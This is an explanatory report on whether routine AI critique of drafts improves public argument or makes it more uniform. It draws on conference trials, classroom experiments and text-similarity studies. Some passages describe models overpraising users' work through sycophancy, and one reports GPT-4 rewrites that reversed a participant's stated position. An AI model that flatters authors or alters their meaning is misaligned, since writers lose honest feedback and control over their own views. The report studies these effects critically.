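# Effects of routine AI critique on the diversity and quality of public argument

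## AI critique of drafts and how people use it

AI critique means comments from an AI model on a person's draft, which the person then revises. Suppose a nurse writes an 800-word opinion piece arguing that her city should make its buses free. Before sending it to the local newspaper, she asks a chatbot what is wrong with it. The chatbot responds that her ridership figures compare a pandemic year with an ordinary one, that she never mentions what would replace the lost fares, and that she assumes people drive because the bus costs money, when they may drive because it is slow. She corrects the figures, adds a paragraph on funding, decides not to address slow buses, and submits the piece, having written all of the text herself. People now do the same with forum posts, policy memos and scientific papers, often routinely, and this could change public argument for better or worse.

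The chatbot in this example runs on a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), an AI system trained on text so that it can write, edit and comment on text. Among the best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web. Then people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The leading companies draw on much the same writing and reward much the same kinds of answer, so their models are more alike than the number of brands suggests. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models from five companies were asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five gave the same advice, which was to keep the hygiene that prevents disease and stop pursuing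 sterility. It also reports that automated evaluators of human preference favour common arguments, which is some reason to think that training on human approval makes models more alike. The models were writing essays from scratch, so these results don't show whether they would also find the same faults in somebody else's essay.

### From checking to ghostwriting

A model can help the nurse with her column in five ways, described here from least to most involved. Narrow checks cover details such as whether a link works, whether the percentages add up, or whether the council really voted in March. Open criticism goes further because she asks what is wrong without saying where to look, so the comments can address the argument as well as the facts. With suggested wording, the model begins to supply text, either by replacing a sentence she has written or, in autocomplete assistance, by proposing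 the next words as she types. In AI rewriting, the model produces the revised text, whether she asked it to polish, edit or expand. In full drafting, she supplies a topic or a position and the model writes the column.

Editors disagree about how much contributors may use AI. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Paul Gigot, the paper's editorial page editor, defended it. His test is whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). The *Journal* does not require its opinion authors to disclose AI use, according to *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Other papers are stricter. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, contacted 24 American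 newspapers, and none of the editors who responded would accept an AI-written op-ed (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The *Financial Times* added a note to a professor's article because he had used AI to condense his own work. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) doubts that such a rule makes sense, since Microsoft Word has been flagging problems in people's sentences for years.

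These quarrels are mostly about who wrote the words, but the nurse wrote all of hers. Critique needs separate treatment because the author decides what to change. A rewrite may contain dozens of small alterations that she has to notice before she can reject them, whereas a criticism changes nothing until she works out a repair herself. Even a comment she rejects may be useful. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) comments on research papers before submission. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tell authors who use it that considering why a suggestion is wrong may lead them to a clarification that other readers need (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

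Experiments on AI rewriting therefore provide only limited evidence about AI critique. If rewriting makes people's prose more alike, authors who use critique but write their own revisions may avoid that effect. Their revisions could still become more alike, however, if many authors receive the same objection and answer it in the same way.

The distinction between critique and suggested wording blurs when a comment contains a replacement sentence. Suppose the nurse's draft claims that free buses "will end congestion downtown". The model comments that this is too strong and suggests "Free buses would take some cars off downtown streets at rush hour." If she pastes that sentence into her column, the model has written part of it, and for that sentence she has received suggested wording, however the software labels it. If she takes only the objection, looks for traffic studies and writes her own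 version, she has received critique.

A writer who makes the model's point in her own words has still adopted the model's repair. She could have found evidence for the strong claim, limited it to one street, or dropped it, but the model's replacement sentence made one repair much easier than the others. She may not notice this. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) warns that writers who insist their ideas are their own may be unable to tell. A comment that only names the fault leaves more of the choice with her. Experiments that record which button people pressed, but not what they took from the comments, will not distinguish writers who adopted the model's repair from those who chose their own.

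### Routine use

AI critique becomes routine when authors seek it by default before publishing, do so for nearly everything they publish, and get it from the same few models. Computer science conferences show how quickly this can happen. In November 2025, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) let authors request a private report from the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before the deadline. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors opted in for more than 80 percent of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. Over twelve days in January 2026, PAT commented on about 4,500 papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a number equal to a little under a fifth of that year's submissions, according to *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*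 (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues). NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, made the same offer in April (NeurIPS, 2026). By September, authors submitting to ICLR could request AI feedback by ticking a box on the submission form.

In 2025 the *Washington Post* was planning to open its opinion section to amateur writers, and Gizmodo described an AI coach, Ember, that would guide them in place of a human editor. The writers would all have used the same sidebar, which GovTech's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns* describes as having entries for "early thesis", "supporting points" and "memorable ending" in the prototype. The article also lists an assistant that offers "developmental questions".

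When thousands of authors routinely consult one model, its tendencies affect all their drafts. A single poor comment harms only one column. A friend who never thinks to ask about cost will let a few weak drafts through, but other people's friends will have different failings.

Public argument covers texts that offer strangers reasons for a conclusion, such as op-eds, forum posts, policy memos and published research. A memo may have only a dozen readers, but it counts because they act on it. Much of the evidence about AI critics covers only research papers, because conferences collect thousands of drafts by a single deadline, human experts review the same drafts, and many errors can be identified definitively. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool, PAT, found about nine in ten of the 29 known errors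 in 26 mathematics and computer science papers.

There is no definitive list of an op-ed's faults to check a critique against. The worst fault may be a consideration the writer left out, and two sensible editors can disagree about whether that is a fault. PAT's developers keep it out of such judgements by having it look for objective errors and suggest improvements, without grading or ranking the paper. A good result on research papers is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can check the nurse's ridership figures, but much weaker evidence that it can assess her assumption about why people drive.

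### RoastMyPost

RoastMyPost, a tool that the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) released in December 2025, comes closer to her situation. It comments on blog posts and research documents, and QURI aimed it at two forums for long argumentative posts: LessWrong, which is devoted to reasoning and AI, and the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes separate evaluators, and an author picks which to run. Link Check confirms that each linked page exists but not that it is relevant. Math Check handles simple arithmetic. Fact Check looks up claims through Perplexity, an AI search service, and then assesses them. Forecast Check finds predictions with percentages attached and compares them with a model's own estimates. Fallacy Check works through a list of possible reasoning errors, the EA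 Epistemic Auditor reviews the whole post and returns at most five comments, and a seventh evaluator checks spelling. At launch, nearly all of the language-model work went to a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so running all seven did not give an author seven independent opinions.

The tool works best on texts of 200 to about 10,000 words with many factual claims and simple formatting. Gooen recommends using it to flag possible problems for a person to review, and acknowledges that its false alarm rate is significant.

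Users found the same. The tool caught one user's mistaken claim that the layers of a language model operate in parallel (only the operations within a layer do), along with a stray "the". On the same post, Fallacy Check kept objecting to leaps of logic in the introduction that the second half justified. Another author got a "hasty generalization" flag on a sentence that most of the post was written to support, and a philosophical blogger got flags for "hidden assumptions" that the drafts discussed openly. This probably happens because the software splits a post into chunks to save time and checks each one separately, so a claim and its defence can land in different chunks. A final step uses the full text to discard some comments, but many bad ones remained. One user got better results by giving Claude the whole post with a simple request.

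Some of the false alarms had other causes. One Fact Check comment stated that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps, apparently because the tool confused the number killed with the number alive at one time. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and a design that reads whole texts would avoid many of the others, so the error rate of December 2025 is a poor guide to later tools. Writers will probably still need to sift the comments, however. In PAT's STOC survey, which Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues report, 92.7 percent of respondents called the feedback very or mostly helpful, while only 55.8 percent judged it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Feedback can evidently be useful even if it is often wrong, provided the writer can tell which comments to discard. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that STOC's authors, who are experts in their fields, did this readily, but a first-time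 columnist may find it harder.

Despite this, one user promised in a comment under the announcement to run every post through RoastMyPost before publishing. Another proposed building it into the forum to check drafts automatically.

### How many people do it

The best count of requests for this kind of help comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated classifier on a sample of conversations up to July 2025. By then, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Writing was one of its three most common uses and the most common at work. Requests to "edit or critique" user-supplied text made up 10.6 percent of all messages, more than any other kind of writing request. ChatGPT was then handling some 2.5 billion messages a day, which would put these requests at roughly a quarter of a billion daily. According to United Nations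 University's summary of the study, two-thirds of writing requests ask for changes to the user's own text, including translation.

That number greatly overstates how often people ask for critique of public arguments. The category combines editing with critique, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is critique. Many of the texts must be emails and job applications. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also leaves out business accounts, since its sample is 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. Writing's share of messages fell from 34 to 24 percent in the study's final year, but the number of writing requests still rose because total traffic grew so fast. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still places writing among the leading uses. It mentions editing as a typical work task but gives no separate figure for critique.

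Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, on articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). It flagged 4.5 percent of the papers' opinion articles from the summer of 2025 for AI use, against 0.7 percent of their news articles. Over the three years from August 2022, it flagged just under 1 percent of opinion articles, most of them as a mixture of human and AI writing. Russell and colleagues stress that they cannot infer what role AI played in mixed texts. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from American newspapers generally, only seven disclosed any AI use.

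Detectors can also start arguments they cannot finish. In November 2026 readers ran a *New York Times* opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through Pangram, which attributed over 70 percent of it to AI. Alpert denies using AI for it and says he knows that the paper prohibits contributors from using generative AI, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*

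Detecting critique is a more basic problem. A detector examines wording, and none of the wording in the nurse's column came from the model, so she would count as a writer who had used no AI. The 4.5 percent therefore covers only rewriting and drafting. The share of columnists who ask a model for objections before they file could be several times higher, and Pangram would not detect it.

People who recommend routine AI critique hope that writers will catch errors and weak steps before their readers do, and that people without an editor or learned friends will have a capable critic. Andreas and colleagues give both as aims of the ICLR programme. The practice also raises three fears. One is homogenization, in which texts by different people become more alike than they would have been without AI. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or agree with the user more than is deserved.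 The third is shared blind spots, kinds of fault that the few models everybody consults regularly fail to point out.

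## Whether AI critique makes an argument better

People who recommend AI critique expect it to make arguments better, and "better" can mean four things. The claims may be true and well supported. The inference may be valid, so that anyone who accepts the claims has good reason to accept the conclusion. The text may answer the strongest objections an informed opponent would raise. Or the prose may be clear and persuasive.

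Following a reasonable comment about style can make an argument less accurate. Suppose the nurse's column on free buses contains the sentence "In both cities I looked at, more people took the bus after fares ended, though one of them also added routes that year." A model comments that the sentence is hedged and buries its point, so she changes it to "When cities scrap fares, people get on the bus." The new sentence is easier to read and more likely to persuade, but it is less well supported. It generalizes from two cities and leaves out the new routes, which may explain the rise in one of them.

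Studies of feedback measure different aspects of an argument's quality. A marking scheme for an economics essay mostly measures whether the claims are right. When strangers choose the better of two online comments, style probably influences their choice a good deal. A count of how often authors revise does not measure quality in any of the four senses.

### The case for an outside critic

The best-known theoretical case is the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade one another and avoid being misled, and they reject the traditional view that people reason mainly to improve their own beliefs. Listeners guard against being misled by considering how far to trust the speaker and checking whether the message fits what they already believe, which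 Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. The theory would explain confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons in favour of what one already thinks, because someone preparing to argue a case needs those reasons and can leave the opposing ones to the other side.

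One piece of evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which an experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Many choose A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10 percent of people get it right alone, and about 70 percent do when groups can exchange reasons. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, adds that somebody in the group must have seen the answer. The others recognise it once they hear the reason.

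Applied to a draft, the theory gives an argument with four premises:

1. An author looks mainly for reasons that support her view, and judges them leniently.
2. Other people judge her reasons strictly, because accepting a bad one could cost them something.
3. She has to respond to their objections, since otherwise she will not persuade them.
4. She can recognise a good objection when somebody else puts it to her.

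If all of these hold, an author who gets outside criticism on a draft will tend to make better arguments than they would have alone.

An author is lenient towards her own reasons whether the critic is a person or a model, but this may matter less than the theory suggests. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but maintains that people now also use it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of decisions. If so, the nurse could find some of her column's faults by rereading it the next morning. A fair test of AI critique would therefore compare it with a careful second reading, but few trials make that comparison.

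The critic's strictness is more doubtful. A human reader is strict because a bad argument could lead her to vote for a scheme that bankrupts the bus company. A model has nothing at stake, so its strictness depends on its training and on what the author asks for. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) makes this objection to chatbots in general, arguing that training on human approval inclines a model to take the user's side. A conversation with the model then resembles the kind of exchange in which people reason well, but only one side is argued. A model trained this way is likely to overpraise the author's work.

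This is a serious problem for an author who asks a chatbot whether her column is convincing, but less so for one who asks for objections, because developers can make a model strict by other means. When Jayaram and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a mathematics paper with a known error and a single request to review it, the model accepted the false claim. Google's PAT, which splits a paper into parts and has the same model examine each at length, constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Pecher found that models arguing with one another can answer questionnaires more accurately, provided the models differ enough. Objections can evidently help even when nobody involved has anything at stake.

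A model also puts little pressure on the author to respond. The nurse can close the chat window, but readers who remain unpersuaded will vote against free buses. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) describes models as poor challengers within a dialogue, and proposes that people use them to examine their own reasoning before a group discussion, where other people will challenge it. Critique before publication fits that arrangement fairly well if people who disagree with the column later read it.

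An author may fail to recognise a good objection because people scrutinise claims they would like to reject more carefully than claims they welcome. The nurse readily accepted the comment about her ridership figures, which took her an hour to address. She left out the one about slow buses, which threatened the whole column, and she may have had a good reason or may have been rationalising. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource* also warns that users can make the opposite mistake and accept a model's comments without examining them.

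### Trials that graded the revised text

The trial closest to the nurse's situation involved 459 tenth-grade pupils learning English, who wrote TOEFL-style argumentative essays. Some got comments from a model, and the rest got only a general instruction to revise, which is roughly the second reading that Evans's objection calls for. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports Meyer and colleagues' finding that the comments improved the revisions by a Cohen's d of 0.19. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the ordinary spread of scores within them, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The pupils who got AI comments also rated their feedback as more useful than the other pupils did, by a d of 1.19. The comments affected these ratings far more than they improved the essays, so an author's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether her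 argument got better.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, found a larger effect when a model helped teachers write comments. Their system, FeedbackWriter, suggested comments to eleven teaching assistants on an introductory economics course with 354 students. For each item in the marking scheme, the software found the relevant sentences in an essay, checked whether they met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore the draft, and students saw only what they had approved. If a student explained how a tax on farm water would affect shoppers but left out producers, the draft might begin "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" Teaching assistants in the comparison group had the same marking scheme and old comments to draw on, but no AI suggestions. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the teaching assistants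 and their class sections to the two conditions, then swapped the conditions for the second assignment.

Average essay scores rose from 47 percent on the first draft to 69 percent on the final one in the AI-assisted group, and from 50 to 67 percent in the comparison group. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and for differences between students and between assistants, Lu and colleagues estimated the AI-assisted group's advantage at five percentage points, or about two more items on the marking scheme (d = 0.50). The five-point figure is safer to use than the d, because final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points. Five points is only about 0.3 of that, so the 0.50 is presumably based on a smaller, adjusted standard deviation.

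The marking scheme rewarded correct economics and ignored style, so the students were improving their claims and filling gaps in their reasoning. This makes the result more relevant to argument than a preference for smoother prose would be. GPT-4o scored the essays with the same scheme that had produced the suggestions, but it agreed with a human expert on 84.6 percent of 2,100 judgements, which is enough to trust that the essays improved. However, they improved by covering points that the instructors had listed in advance, and nobody can write such a list for a column about free buses. The assistants had also removed the bad suggestions before any student saw them, which the nurse has to do for herself.

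Students who had received AI-assisted comments wrote better essays, but they did no better on an optional quiz on the same economics, given the day after the final draft was due. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* also describes a trial with 257 programming students, in which almost all the benefits of AI feedback disappeared once the students no longer had it. These results may not matter to newspaper readers, who see only the finished column, but they count against the larger hope that routine critique will teach authors to reason better by themselves.

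*Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025) compared AI feedback directly with teacher feedback in Zurich. Ninety university students wrote an analysis of an imaginary school, then revised it using comments from a teacher, a fellow student, or a version of GPT-4 that had the course materials. They did not know which source their comments came from. Coders scored the quality of scientific argument out of 4. Revisions averaged 3.04 after teacher feedback and 2.59 after AI feedback, a large difference (d = 0.82). Revisions after fellow students' comments scored in between, without a clear difference from either. The source of the comments made no detectable difference to the accuracy and coverage of the content. The AI group also did worst on formal matters such as citation style and typing errors.

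Students rated the AI feedback as fairer than the teachers' (8.5 against 6.7 out of 10), even though it helped their arguments less.

The Zurich trial was small, with about thirty students in each group, and it had no group without feedback. The instructions also limited everyone to brief remarks on a nine-item form and a closing paragraph of at most 200 words, which kept the model from commenting on everything at length. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might close the gap with the teachers, who had about half an hour for each submission. The finding that two critics can be equally good for a text's content but very unequal for its argument will probably last. The results also fit with FeedbackWriter's, since the model added to what the teachers noticed in the economics course but replaced the teachers in Zurich.

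### Whether experienced authors act on the comments

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offered AI feedback to researchers who had not asked for it and, unlike students revising for a grade, had no obligation to use it. The experiment covered 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review, and half were chosen at random to receive feedback. In June and August 2024, the researchers who wrote those papers received an email with a private link to an AI-written review, along with alternative titles and a grammar check. The other researchers received nothing.

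Over the next month, the papers in the feedback group had 12.55 percent more revisions than the others. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this amounted to one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many recipients must have ignored the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was presumably larger.

The increase was about 20 percent for papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and about as large for early-career authors and those with few widely cited papers. Wang and colleagues detected no effect for established authors or for papers with an author in an English-speaking country. They suggest that AI feedback helps most where criticism from colleagues is hard to get. This is plausible, and if true it would be good news for first-time columnists without an editor. But detecting an effect in one group and not in another does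 not establish that the effect differs between them.

Revising a paper also doesn't necessarily make it better. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions with software and found signs that the extra changes concerned substance more than wording, but nobody graded the papers before and after. Some authors may have revised only because an email reminded them of the paper. Critique may also lead some people to use AI for rewriting. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little trace of AI, those who received the feedback used slightly more AI-generated text in their papers over the following year than those who didn't (an estimated 15.0 percent of the text, compared with 14.2 percent).

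An experiment on peer reviews at the 2025 ICLR conference provides stronger evidence that a model's comments can improve a text. A peer review is closer to an op-ed than most scientific papers are, because it is short and gives a stranger reasons for a verdict. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a Review Feedback Agent that privately sent comments to the writers of nearly 19,000 randomly chosen reviews. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the reviewed paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms.

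Among reviewers who received comments, 26.6 percent updated their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent of the comparison group. Two AI researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89 percent of the time. That figure overstates the system's typical benefit, because all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of its suggestions. Overall, reviewers adopted 17.7 percent of the comments. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group got into the conference slightly more often than papers with none (32.3 versus 30.8 percent), but chance could explain the difference. Acceptance rates are also weak evidence about review quality either way, since better reviews should help some papers get in and keep others out.

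One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent replied that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The new question is more precise. It is also what Mercier and Sperber would expect from someone looking for reasons to support an existing view of the paper. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task. The agent suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both in word for word.

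### Which faults AI critics find

Authors who used PAT before the STOC and ICML deadlines reported more serious repairs. Of 733 respondents at ICML, 35.4 percent said that it had found a significant error in their theoretical results, which took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent ran new experiments because of its comments. At STOC, where the papers consist largely of proofs, 11.6 percent of 124 respondents reported such an error. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML's figure is higher because its authors are less rigorous about theory. Clearer writing was the most common improvement, reported by 85 percent of respondents at STOC and 87 percent at ICML.

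These surveys have no comparison group, and the 857 responses from the two conferences equal less than a fifth of the number of papers PAT examined. Authors who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond, but an author who admits to a broken proof has little reason to make it up. One author described a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" and took seven or eight pages of new technical content to fix. PAT also makes substantial errors. At ICML, only 64.8 percent of respondents considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual, and it sometimes flagged a sound proof as wrong.

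*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reviews with human ones. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human reviews. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about both kinds of review, using a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They also rated the AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews misjudged how novel or important a paper was. Among reviewers and committee members, 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would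 probably have caught, and 14 percent disagreed.

People can like a review that misses a great deal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that a helpful or human-like review does not show that the evaluation is reliable. Biswas and colleagues came closer to measuring reliability by planting faults. They had a model insert 783 faults of five kinds into published papers, one at a time, and counted how often two AI critics noticed them. One critic was a model given a single prompt asking for a review. The other was the conference's full system, which examines a paper in stages, runs code, searches the web and criticises its own first draft.

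| Kind of planted fault | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the mathematics or method | 61% | 76% |
| Adequacy of the experiments | 52% | 75% |
| How the paper frames its problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance compared with earlier work | 26% | 45% |

Both critics were best at finding faults in technical correctness and worst at finding faults in significance. The full system's significance stage caught 53 percent of the significance faults on its own, so the system left out some of what that stage had caught when it compiled its final review. The percentages do not count false alarms, and a model decided whether each review had identified the fault.

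The nurse's chatbot resembles the critic with a single prompt, so it will probably miss more than the specialised systems do. PAT found nine in ten of the known mathematical errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 55 percent. Single requests are improving, however. The best result was 21 percent when other researchers first published that collection of errors, though a stricter marking rule explains some of the difference.

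The order of the rows probably holds for op-eds too, which is a worse result for them because correctness is a smaller part of an op-ed's quality than of a research paper's. The nurse's column could have every figure right and still fail if people in her city drive because the bus is slow.

### What a model prefers in a disagreement

On divisive questions, a model may also judge contributions by a different standard from the people it advises. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, using Reddit threads about homosexuality and Islam. GPT-4 wrote pairs of replies that took the same side, one logical (supporting a position step by step) and one dialectical (considering several viewpoints and seeking a middle ground). The researchers then asked 103 people in India and the United States, and GPT-4 itself,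 which reply in each pair was more constructive.

People chose the dialectical reply 68 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 84 percent of the time, which makes GPT-4 about 1.2 times as likely to choose it. Shahid and colleagues describe GPT-4 as 2.46 times likelier to prefer it, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares GPT-4's odds of about five to one with people's odds of about two to one. People most often cited solutions, logic and facts as reasons for their choices, while GPT-4 most often cited balance and politeness.

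Even a modest preference like this could matter in a critic, because it could affect how an author answers objections. An author answers an objection by showing why it fails or by changing the claim so that it no longer applies. A dialectical reply may do neither. In one pair about gay and transgender rights, the logical reply argued that restrictive laws do real harm, while the dialectical one recommended balancing personal freedom with respectful dialogue. The dialectical reply is gentler, but it mostly doesn't argue for a position. If a model's critique recommends that the nurse acknowledge taxpayers' concerns, she could work out what free buses would cost each household. She could also write that both riders and taxpayers have a point, which is easier and might satisfy the critique just as well.

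In a second experiment, Shahid and colleagues had another 103 people write constructive comments. Half wrote alone. The rest wrote a draft, had GPT-4 rewrite it at least once, and could then accept, edit or reject the result. Judges who saw one comment of each kind picked the AI-assisted one as more constructive 64 percent of the time. When people used GPT-4's version, their comments grew from an average of 49 words to 73 and became more positive and less toxic. The rewriting did not make different people's comments more alike on the researchers' measures of wording and meaning.

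The AI rewrites sometimes changed what people were saying. An Indian participant who wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage got back a comment in favour of it. Others found the new versions "too moderate". The judges never saw the drafts, so they could not have noticed these changes, and they could find a comment more constructive even if it no longer expressed its author's opinion. This is a risk of AI rewriting, and an author who receives only criticism keeps control of her position. GPT-4's preference for balance is more relevant to critique, because critics largely judge which version of an argument is better. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiment did not test whether this preference affects its comments on drafts.

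The case for AI critique is already good for faults that somebody can check. Models find most planted errors in mathematics and method, authors confirm that some of the real errors models found would have embarrassed them, and students with AI-assisted comments omit less. A critique will probably make the nurse's figures more accurate if she checks the comments.

None of these studies had people write about a disputed public question, gave some of them AI criticism but no AI rewriting, and graded the four kinds of quality separately. A feasible trial could give half the writers a model's objections and have the other half reread their drafts a day later. Fact-checkers could grade the claims, logicians the inferences, and ordinary readers the prose. Opponents of free buses could judge whether each column states and answers their best objection. They would disagree about which objection is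 best, so the researchers would need to ask several of them.

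## What diversity of argument is and how it is measured

AI critique could improve every column in a newspaper and still leave readers worse served if it led all the columns to make the same case. Whether it has that effect depends on what counts as the same case. Two texts can be alike in some respects and different in others, so the table separates six levels at which they can be compared. The main argument is the overall claim a text defends, and a sub-argument is a single reason or piece of evidence offered for it.

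| Level | How two columns about bus fares might differ |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Scrap the fares" or "The council ought to abolish charges" |
| Structure | One opens with its demand, while the other opens with a patient waiting at a bus stop |
| Sub-arguments | One cites missed hospital appointments, the other a survey of job seekers |
| Main argument | Fares should go because they keep poor residents at home, or because collecting them slows the buses |
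| Side taken | For free buses or against them |
| Strength of stance | "Abolish fares this year" or "Consider a trial on one route" |

Suppose the nurse argues that fares keep poor residents at home, and her evidence is the appointments her patients miss. A student makes the same main argument, but her evidence is classmates who turned down jobs across town. Their columns take the same side and share a main argument, but their sub-arguments differ. If a chatbot then polishes the nurse's column and an opponent's column into the same brisk prose, those two will be worded alike but take opposite sides. A city deciding about fares loses a good deal if its columnists all give the same reason, but little if they all write similar sentences.

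AI critique is more likely to affect some levels than others. The nurse's chatbot didn't change her wording, but it prompted a new paragraph on funding, which changed her sub-arguments. Writers who are told that a claim is too strong usually weaken their stance. If many authors get the same comments, their columns should become more alike in sub-arguments and stance first, and a study that examined only wording would miss this.

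### Similarity of text embeddings

Most research on homogenization compares texts by their embeddings rather than examining their arguments directly. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a model computes from a text. The numbers work like map coordinates, and texts on similar subjects usually end up close together. Researchers compare two texts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs in a group measures how alike its texts are. This method takes little enough computation to run on millions of texts. Two 2024 experiments, by Padmakumar and He and by Doshi and Hauser, used it to show that people who write with a model's help produce more similar texts, and most later work on the subject builds on them.

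Average similarity combines several kinds of likeness and can also change for reasons unrelated to likeness. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022. They cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the original finding. When they replaced each comment in the study with a random one of about the same length, most of the effect remained. The measure had detected that conservative users' comments, which had been getting shorter, stopped getting shorter.

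The embedding model in that study, DeBERTa, was a poor choice because it had not been trained to compare texts. It gave two random comments a similarity of 0.92, while a model built for comparison gave them 0.11. Better models reduce this problem, but with some of them the score also varies with text length.

Embedding similarity also mixes style with subject matter. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025), Icard, Zve and colleagues used a book by Raymond Queneau that retells one quarrel on a bus in dozens of styles, and a book of very short news items by Félix Fénéon that covers many subjects in one style. They also had GPT-4o produce versions with the styles swapped. In most of the twelve models they tested, changing the subject spread the embeddings out more than changing the style did. Style also affected the embeddings, though less consistently in English than in French. A drop in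 average similarity could therefore come from more varied prose, more varied subjects or both.

The most serious weakness of embeddings for studying public argument is that they poorly capture which side a text is on. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed three embedding models to find arguments supporting or attacking a claim. In one test, 39.7 percent of the results from the best overall model were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2 percent, but researchers who study homogenization mostly use embedding models without such training. With those models, the nurse's column would score as very similar to a column calling free buses a waste of money.

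None of this overturns the original experiments. Liu and Shu re-measured Doshi and Hauser's short stories with three embedding models, and the stories by writers who had seen an AI idea were still more alike. Doshi and Hauser had assigned writers to the two groups at random, and both groups wrote under the same conditions, so little besides the AI ideas could have caused the difference. Comparisons over time are riskier. After allowing for length, Liu and Shu found no jump in similarity after ChatGPT's release within either the liberal or the conservative group, in six million comments on two political forums. They also found no jump on the technical question-and-answer sites they examined. The political forum results are some of the little evidence about real public argument, and they are mildly reassuring. But forum users may not have used AI much, and an embedding could miss a narrowing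 in the reasons they gave.

### The unique rate

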